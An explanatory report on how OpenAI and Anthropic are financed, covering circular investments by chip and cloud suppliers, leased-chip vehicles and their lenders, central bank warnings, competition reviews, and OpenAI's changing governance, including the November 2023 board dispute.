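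In May, Anthropic (2026) still described AWS as its main cloud provider. But it has promised Google more money than AWS, over a shorter period, and expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google-designed chips from Google and other suppliers between 2028 and 2031.

### Nvidia, Broadcom and the $26 billion placement

Nvidia sells chips to almost every lab and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced a plan to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The plan was a non-binding letter of intent, and Nvidia later agreed to a smaller investment of $30 billion in OpenAI's early-2026 funding round.

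In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Azure and to take up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity with Nvidia chips, according to InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025). Industry executives put the cost of a gigawatt at $20 billion to $25 billion. Part of that pays for buildings and power rather than Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia's sales could still easily exceed its investment.

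Nvidia bought another $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the $26 billion placement of November 2026. This was probably new money, because the prospectus passage quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* describes Google's purchase, but not Nvidia's, as part of an earlier commitment. AMD had already promised to invest up to $5 billion alongside 2 gigawatts of its chips, according to Forkast, and bought $2.5 billion of shares in the placement.

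Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, finances Anthropic more directly. Rijo reported that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on chips. Broadcom provides no cash under this agreement, so Anthropic can use the financing only for chip rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain terms. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, and at 9 percent the debt would double in just under eight years.

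### How does circular financing work?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, has grown and now needs $10 billion of chips. A chipmaker buys a tenth of Larkfield for $10 billion, which values the lab at $100 billion. Larkfield spends the whole $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. Later that year, other investors trade Larkfield's shares at twice the price, so the chipmaker's stake is worth $20 billion.

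The next year, Larkfield's valuation halves. It raises no new money, so it buys no chips. The table shows what the chipmaker reports each year, before tax.

| Chipmaker's result, in $ billions | Good year: profit | Good year: cash | Bad year: profit | Bad year: cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in Larkfield | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips sold to Larkfield | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of making the chips | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
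| Change in the value of its stake | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+16** | **−4** | **−10** | **0** |

In the good year, the chipmaker reports a $16 billion profit and has $4 billion less cash. In the bad year, its result is $26 billion worse, even though it spends nothing. When investors lose faith in Larkfield, the chipmaker's sales and the value of its investment fall together.

If Larkfield then fails completely, the chipmaker writes off the remaining $10 billion. Over the whole period it has lost $4 billion, the cost of making the chips. An ordinary investor who put $10 billion into Larkfield would lose all of it. This difference helps explain why suppliers are willing to make such deals. But the chipmaker's loss is this small only if it had chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, supplying Larkfield has cost the chipmaker $10 billion.

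Microsoft recorded a gain of this kind in the last quarter of 2025. Its profit was $38.5 billion including the effects of its OpenAI investment and $30.9 billion without them, based on figures in the Associated Press's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). The extra $7.6 billion came from OpenAI's restructuring, not from sales to customers.

### Is the demand real?

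Critics say circular deals make demand for AI look larger than it is. If suppliers give labs money to buy their products, sales can rise even when no one else wants more AI. In *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*, Chivers (2025) reported analysts' concern that AI investment was outpacing earnings.

Defenders of these investments can point out that suppliers have long financed their buyers. General Motors, for example, set up a company in 1919 to lend money to car buyers. This works as long as the buyers can eventually pay. In the late 1990s, the telephone-equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to young telecoms companies, and it lost both the loans and the sales when many of them went bankrupt. The comparison therefore supports the defenders' case only if the labs earn enough from their own customers to pay their suppliers.

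In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz noted that it also still held almost all the money it had raised, so most of its suppliers' investment had not gone back to them as sales. The criticism that suppliers were funding their own sales was stronger for 2025, when Anthropic spent more on compute than it took in from customers.

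Anthropic also has more large customers. By September 2026, more than 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Five customers still supplied about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic hasn't named them, but it counts the cloud companies among its customers, so some of this revenue may come from its own investors.

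OpenAI looks much more dependent on investors. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, about the same as Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, so it had to cover its other spending, including wages and payments to other suppliers, with money it had raised. Most of that money wasn't Microsoft's, since Microsoft booked more revenue from OpenAI in one year than it had invested in total. Strictly speaking, then, Microsoft isn't just getting its own money back, but its sales to OpenAI depend on continued funding from other investors, of which Amazon and Nvidia are two of the largest.

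Promised future sales are the weakest evidence of demand. Cloud companies report a "backlog", the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet used. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic together made up about half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Their share, about $1 trillion, is more than eight times the two labs' combined annualised revenue in the autumn. The cloud companies can collect all of it only if the labs grow several times over or keep raising money.

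Critics also worry that one failure would cause others, and the figures support them. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would lose a tenth of its revenue, much of its backlog and the value of its stake. It might also not recover the $7.2 billion that OpenAI owed it for past business at the end of September. Microsoft would very probably survive, because it had $82 billion of other revenue that quarter. Smaller suppliers, and the companies that borrow to build data centres for the labs, have less to fall back on.

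The damage could also spread from one lab to the other. At the IPO price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $150 billion and Amazon's about $160 billion. If Anthropic's share price halved, Google would lose about $75 billion on paper and Amazon about $80 billion. Amazon might then be less willing to pay the rest of what it has promised OpenAI, unless its contract requires it to.

### How much power do the partners have?

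Anthropic has given its partners little formal power. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* reports that the companies in the November placement all received Class N shares. These have the same claim on Anthropic's value as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but carry no votes except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer. The partner can therefore sell at about the ordinary market price, so the lack of votes does little to reduce the value of its investment.

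Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. Its contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent, and Google's contract sets a cap of 14.99 percent, although each company can waive its own cap. The 12 percent cap probably counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which would explain how Amazon could hold 14.7 percent of the issued shares after the IPO.

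A partner can have considerable influence without votes, as Microsoft did in November 2023 when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff after the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The most obvious source of partners' influence over Anthropic is the computing capacity they supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic has had to buy elsewhere, often at higher cost. It could move work between partners, but it has told investors that doing so would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

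Many of Anthropic's customers also buy through these partners. When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In 2025 the fee was about 16 cents per dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic had to pay for the compute out of the remaining 84 cents or so, and often paid Amazon for it. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of the money that Anthropic's customers owed it. A dispute with either could therefore delay Anthropic's cash even if every customer paid on time.

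These fees may be rising. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to partners that sell Claude were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase equal to about a third of its sales through the three cloud companies. Either the cloud companies now take a larger cut, or much of the money went to other sales partners. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and could steer customers towards their own models.

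Anthropic also has some leverage. In May it described Claude as the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds, so a cloud company that dropped Claude would send customers to its two main rivals. Anthropic has also found suppliers outside this group, including SpaceX. It can cancel most of its deal for SpaceX computing capacity with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). OpenAI's experience also suggests that labs have leverage. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights within seven months, and in that time OpenAI found another cloud company willing to invest tens of billions of dollars.

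### What have competition authorities found?

Competition authorities in the United States and Britain examined these partnerships before most of the largest deals were made. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based on documents about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services, which is a form of circular financing. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, limit other developers' access to compute and skilled workers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

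Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether the deals counted as mergers. In 2024 it decided it could not investigate Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic under merger law. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Merger law is mainly concerned with who can direct a company, so it may not cover a supplier whose power comes from capacity and contracts. A partnership is even less likely to count as a merger if the investor's shares carry no votes.

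The US Justice Department went further in its case against Google's search monopoly, proposing in November 2024 that Google should have to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the idea in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm the company. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. An order to end one of these partnerships would threaten Anthropic much more now than in 2025, because the company relies on the same few partners for money, compute and almost half of its sales.

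## Who borrows for the data centres, and who bears the loss if a lab cannot pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have borrowed little from banks or bond investors in their own names. Other companies owe most of the debt behind the labs' computing capacity. They borrow to buy chips or build data centres, and rely on the labs' payments to repay the loans. If a lab stopped paying, those companies' owners and the lenders without a guarantee would generally lose money first. The chip companies that have promised to cover part of the shortfall would lose money next.

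Companies borrowed more than $410 billion in bond markets alone from January to late August 2026 for data centres and other AI investments, according to Business Today's *SoftBank could raise up to $20 billion in bonds*. The table shows some of the largest debts that depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. The amounts can't be added up, because some are loans already paid out and others are promises to lend.

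| Borrower | Debt | Connection to the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $15 billion credit line, apparently unused in September 2026 | Its own debt |
| OpenAI | $4 billion credit line in October 2024 | Its own debt |
| Two companies set up to buy chips | $34.5 billion and $63 billion, promised in June and October 2026 | Anthropic leases the chips |
| Five data-centre projects | $15.2 billion | Anthropic will use the buildings |
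| Oracle | $125.3 billion at the end of August 2026 | OpenAI has a $300 billion contract with it |
| SoftBank | Up to $25 billion against its Arm shares, $10 billion against its OpenAI stake, about $11 billion of new bonds | It borrows to buy OpenAI shares |

### The labs' own debt

A revolving credit line lets a company borrow up to a limit, repay the money and borrow again. OpenAI got a $4 billion line in October 2024, and Anthropic got a $2.5 billion line in May 2025, according to Insider.gr's *H Anthropic έκλεισε χρηματοδότηση 2,5 δισ. δολαρίων*. Anthropic arranged to raise its limit to $15 billion shortly before it published its prospectus, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*.

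Anthropic doesn't seem to have used this credit. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit lines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. About $132 billion was cash and investments, leaving about $15 billion, which is the whole credit line. OpenAI hasn't published its debts.

Mowshowitz advised investors to treat Anthropic's convertible notes as already converted, and on that view they hardly count as borrowing. The $42 billion of notes that Anthropic may give Broadcom in place of chip rent are closer to an ordinary loan, and they cost Anthropic more in a bad year. UA.News reported that if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, a higher interest rate applies and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. If it converted, Broadcom would get $100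 worth of shares for every $85 it was owed, at the other shareholders' expense.

### Oracle and SoftBank

Oracle, a software company that now also rents out computing power, has to build data centres before OpenAI will pay to use them. At the end of August 2026 it owed $125.34 billion, almost twice its revenue in its last financial year, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Some of this debt is for other customers, including Meta and xAI.

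In February, Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026 and expected to issue no more debt that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Oracle shares rise as US$50 billion fundraising eases data centre funding fears* (2026). But in November it sold another $10 billion of bonds. By then the rating agency S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating, a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, to one step above "junk". Demand for the bonds peaked at $38 billion, but investors wanted the longest ones to yield 3.35 percentage points more than US government bonds, about what a junk-rated company would offer. Oracle's shares fell 9 percent on the day it announced the sale.

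If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still have to repay these bonds. Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses, and its lenders would lose money only if its other business couldn't cover the debt.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has committed nearly $65 billion to OpenAI and has borrowed heavily to pay for it. In September 2026 it began selling about $11 billion of bonds, mainly to fund a $10 billion instalment due on October 1, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank launches $11 billion bond sale to fund OpenAI investment* (2026). OpenAI receives this money as equity, but SoftBank has to repay its bondholders whatever happens to OpenAI. SoftBank is junk-rated, and the yield on one of its dollar bonds rose from 6.7 percent in January to 8.2 percent in September.

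SoftBank can also borrow up to $25 billion against its shares in Arm, a chip designer, under a loan that expires in September 2027. Lenders on such loans can usually demand cash or more collateral if the shares fall. Arm's shares would probably fall if other AI shares did, so SoftBank might have to find cash just as its OpenAI stake was losing value. OpenAI would then lose the help of one of its largest funders, though it wouldn't owe SoftBank's lenders anything.

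### How does a chip lease become a loan?

The clearest example is a deal that Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced in June with Broadcom and Blackstone. It pays for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic, using chips that Google designed with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
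2. A new company, AI XPV Platform, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from Apollo's funds, Blackstone and several banks. It is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one asset and borrow against it.
3. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they always have chips to claim in return for what they have lent.
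4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. Broadcom promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

Anthropic therefore gets the chips without raising $34.5 billion upfront. The vehicle owns the chips, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, the vehicle's lenders wouldn't have to share them with Anthropic's other creditors.

The lenders are divided into three groups with different levels of protection.

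| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Separate loans pay for the buildings that house the chips. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, will rent and make available to Anthropic. Google, the largest chip supplier in this chain, has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, project companies of the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent against a ten-year lease.

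### What happens if Anthropic misses a payment?

Suppose Anthropic defaults at the worst moment for the chip lenders, when they have paid out all $34.5 billion and received none of it back. Broadcom could take over the lease and keep up the payments, or it could arrange a sale of the chips. The table shows who would lose at different sale prices, ignoring interest and the cost of the sale.

| Chips sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
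| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The B lenders lose first, because the A1 and A2 lenders have first claim on the money from selling the chips. Broadcom loses next, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The A lenders lose only if the chips are almost worthless or Broadcom can't pay. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early loans before the last chips arrive.

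Anthropic would presumably stop paying for the buildings as well. If Fluidstack then missed its rent at Lake Mariner, Google could pay the rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the $3.2 billion debt. Google's promise takes effect only when the lease starts. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has committed to finishing the buildings.

None of this looks likely soon. Anthropic had about $237 billion after its IPO, roughly twice the $113 billion that lenders have promised the chip vehicles and data-centre projects in the table at the start of this section. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic's money would last until autumn 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. The June deal's five-year leases should end in 2031 or 2032, so lenders would need the guarantee mainly in the last year or two, by which time Anthropic should have repaid most of the debt.

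The second chip deal, in October, leaves a larger share of the debt without a guarantee. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion for another vehicle that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the vehicle repays first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom's support equals only that amount. The other $19.5 billion, or 31 percent of the total, has no guarantee, compared with 13 percent of the June deal.

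After a default, Broadcom would pay the difference if the equipment sold for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $6.25 billion and the junior lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion.

Even the banks with the safer loans had to be persuaded. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months asking them for more than $40 billion, and some became increasingly nervous, according to ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. They agreed after receiving higher interest rates and further assurances about Broadcom's guarantee. Epoch AI had concluded in August that a shortage of financing was unlikely to limit the growth of AI computing in the near term. The October deal supports that conclusion because the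 banks did lend the money, but lenders had become harder to convince.

### Why does OpenAI need a guarantee?

OpenAI has no credit rating, so lenders have to judge for themselves whether it will still be paying rent in ten or twenty years. It is young, has large losses, and has never been through a long downturn. Lenders want a higher interest rate for that risk, and many insurers and pension funds have limits on how much unrated or junk-rated debt they can hold. OpenAI can avoid some of the extra cost if a financially stronger company promises to cover the lenders' losses.

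Anthropic's June deal gives a rough idea of how much a guarantee saves. Anthropic didn't have a credit rating either, Capacity reported. The A2 lenders, who had Broadcom's guarantee, accepted 5.75 percent, while the B lenders wanted 8.5 percent. On $24 billion of debt, that difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI points out that the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. OpenAI would probably pay more than Anthropic for an unguaranteed loan, since it loses much more money.

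OpenAI's largest known guarantee is from Nvidia, for up to $105 billion. It relates to a data-centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned developer, is building and OpenAI will lease for 20 years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the campus. The guarantee can end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, according to Avcioglu's *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI* (2026).

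If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, tell SB Energy to find another tenant or start a sale. It then pays any shortfall between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum value. For example, if the minimum for one building were $20 billion and SB Energy recovered $14 billion, Nvidia would pay $6 billion. OpenAI has agreed to pay Nvidia back, but it probably couldn't repay much if it were bankrupt.

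This guarantee protects SB Energy much less than a promise to pay OpenAI's rent would. Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026) makes the same distinction. Nvidia described the guarantee a little more broadly, as covering part of the lease and power payments as well as the site's minimum value, but not all of OpenAI's obligations. Any loss the guarantee doesn't cover would fall first on SB Energy's owners, who include SoftBank, Nvidia and OpenAI itself, and then on its lenders.

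SB Energy hadn't settled how much it would borrow for the campus when Nvidia announced the guarantee in August. SB Energy's future lenders will depend more on OpenAI's growth than Anthropic's lenders do on Anthropic's growth. On the earlier estimate, OpenAI would run out of cash by autumn 2029 if its revenue didn't grow and it raised no more money. The first part of the campus should open in 2028, when 20 years of rent will still be due.

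### What makes these loans fragile?

Chips may lose value faster than the borrower repays the debt. Suppose a vehicle borrows $100 million for chips and repays $20 million a year. If better chips halve the resale value of the old ones in the first year, and the vehicle defaults at the end of that year, it still owes $80 million but its chips are worth only $50 million. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November 2026 that much AI debt outlasts the useful life of the assets it pays for, especially advanced chips, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

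Lenders can reduce this risk with short terms, as in Anthropic's five-year chip lease. Buildings last longer and can house several generations of chips, but they are worth much less without a tenant that needs that much computing power.

Many of the loans also depend on the same few companies. Anthropic's payments support all of the roughly $113 billion borrowed for its chips and buildings. Broadcom guarantees both chip deals and could have to pay up to about $72 billion on them. It would also lose sales if a large customer failed, so it would be weaker just when lenders needed its money. Moody's, another rating agency, called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it backed several such deals in a short time, according to Khaleej Times. UA.News reported that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said supplier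 guarantees may make each loan safer for its lenders while concentrating risk elsewhere in the system.

Another danger is that a loan falls due when nobody wants to replace it. SoftBank often pays off one loan with another, and its September bonds also replaced a $10 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until longer-term funding arrives. If lenders refused to renew its Arm loan in September 2027, SoftBank might have to sell assets even if OpenAI were doing well. Anthropic's June chip vehicle is less exposed to this risk because the lease payments gradually repay its debt.

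Lenders' strongest answer to these worries is that computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic had to pay much higher prices for extra compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, so a lender that repossessed chips that year would probably have found another user. Scarcity protects lenders well if one lab fails because of a scandal or a poor model and its customers move to rivals, but much less if demand for AI falls everywhere, because many lenders would then be trying to sell chips at once.

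Scarcity also protects the value of some chips better than others. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Google is an obvious buyer because it runs its own AI on them, but it might want a large discount if few others were bidding.

### What have central banks warned about?

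Central banks worry mainly that losses on AI could spread from shareholders to lenders. According to Realtid's account of the ECB's November review, most of the largest cloud companies spent more cash than they generated in 2026, and together they issued over $200 billion of bonds in the United States. The ECB also estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which are promises to pay that don't yet count as debt. These commitments were much larger than the debts in the companies' accounts.

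The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said that risks to financial stability "remain elevated, given persistent geoeconomic uncertainty and growing exposure to AI", according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). According to Realtid's *ECB varnar*, he also pointed to the growing role of private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) and was worried about high borrowing, a lack of transparency and the funds' links to banks and insurers.

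In May, the ECB compared US private credit with subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the 2008 financial crisis. It put private credit at about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, compared with $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2006. But subprime mortgages were about twice as large relative to the US economy, Ara reported. The ECB also said that private credit funds borrow little and that most of their money is long-term, so investors can't all demand it back in a panic. The $1.4 trillion covers lending to all kinds of companies, not just AI, so the comparison is a useful warning about how large the market has become, but it doesn't show that AI loans are as bad as subprime mortgages were.

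The ECB also tested how euro-area institutions might fare if disappointing AI revenue caused losses in private credit. In its scenario, pension funds lost 5 to 6 percent of their assets, insurers about 4 percent and banks no more than 1.3 percent of their equity, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The scenario also included a fall in shares and risky bonds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Direct losses from private credit were "limited", and the wider fall in markets was the larger danger for insurers and pension funds.

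Euro-area banks have lent fairly little to the industry directly. By June 2026 they had promised €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, and the borrowers hadn't yet used €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*.

The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund gave similar warnings in April, Shaping Tomorrow reported. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, said weaknesses in risky lending, including private credit, were getting worse, and it asked for more work on AI. The IMF warned about circular financing between AI companies and their suppliers, which makes it more likely that a lab's lenders, guarantors and shareholders would all lose money at once.

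## Who controls OpenAI?

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It owns less than a quarter of the business, but it alone appoints the directors, so investors, suppliers and lenders can't elect their own board. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed within five days to take him back. The table shows how the structure has changed since OpenAI began.

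| Date | Structure | What funders could get | Who chose the directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing, because they were donors | The nonprofit's board |
| 2019 | For-profit subsidiary with capped returns | Profits up to a limit | The nonprofit's board |
| December 2024 (proposal) | Independent public benefit corporation | Ordinary shares with no limit | No longer the nonprofit |
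| May 2025 (revised proposal) | Public benefit corporation under the nonprofit | Ordinary shares with no limit | The nonprofit's board |
| October 2025 | The revised proposal takes effect | Ordinary shares with no limit | The nonprofit's board |

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI told the US tax authorities in 2016 that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. It also planned no joint ventures with for-profit companies. Co-founder Elon Musk gave $38 million. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either by holding a majority stake in a new for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud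 Latest* (2026).

Donations couldn't pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could share in the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for 1 percent of all future profits. The cap limits this investor to $1 billion.

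| Total profits paid out | 1 percent of the profits | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives the excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap costs investors nothing unless OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. That seemed remote in 2019, so investors could easily accept the cap. It became a much larger concession as OpenAI grew.

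The nonprofit did little after 2019, and its main asset was its control of the business. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), presumably because most of the research moved to the subsidiary.

### November 2023

The nonprofit had no shareholders, so nobody outside its board could overrule the directors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed the sixth director, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman,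 as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, had no board seat and learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Some investors considered suing, but they had put their money into a company whose founding documents placed the nonprofit's mission ahead of their profits.

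The board instead appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday night. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

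Many employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Without it, employees might have had to accept a much lower price, or found no buyer at all if OpenAI had fallen apart. The sale went ahead after Altman came back. Money was probably not the only motive, since many employees trusted Altman and the board had given them no good reason to stop.

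The directors gave way because they controlled the company but not the people and computers that made it valuable. OpenAI's staff could resign, and Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to its models, so a team that moved to Microsoft could have continued much of its work. The board would then have controlled a company with few employees and little prospect of raising money. Giving way was even defensible on safety grounds, because the alternative was to lose most of the team to a company that no nonprofit controlled.

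Many people read the episode as evidence that financial interests will always override this kind of governance. The investors had no votes but still got the outcome they wanted. The pending share sale supports this view because it gave staff a reason to side with the investors.

Other people blame how the board acted. It surprised its largest partner, never explained itself to the staff and had no successor ready who would support its decision. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Such details might have persuaded some employees if the board had published them at the time. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority after a breakdown in trust. It also found that Altman's conduct did not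 require his dismissal, and that the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances.

The result was also arguably a compromise, though a lopsided one. Altman accepted an investigation and spent almost four months off the board, but three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The order of events suggests that the staff's threat was decisive. Investors had lobbied all weekend, and the board had still appointed Shear. The board gave in only after almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. Fewer employees would probably have signed if the board had explained itself better, but Microsoft would still have been offering them jobs.

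### Why did OpenAI change its structure again?

By October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion and wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. They had no votes, so they attached conditions to their money. Investors in that month's $6.6 billion funding round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

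In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into an independent public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would receive shares and run charitable programmes but no longer oversee the business. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to approve the plan or at least not oppose it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that have assets in the state.

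Opponents argued that OpenAI was giving away something that belonged to the public. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reported that in April 2025 a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation said OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets". OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to pressure from the two attorneys general.

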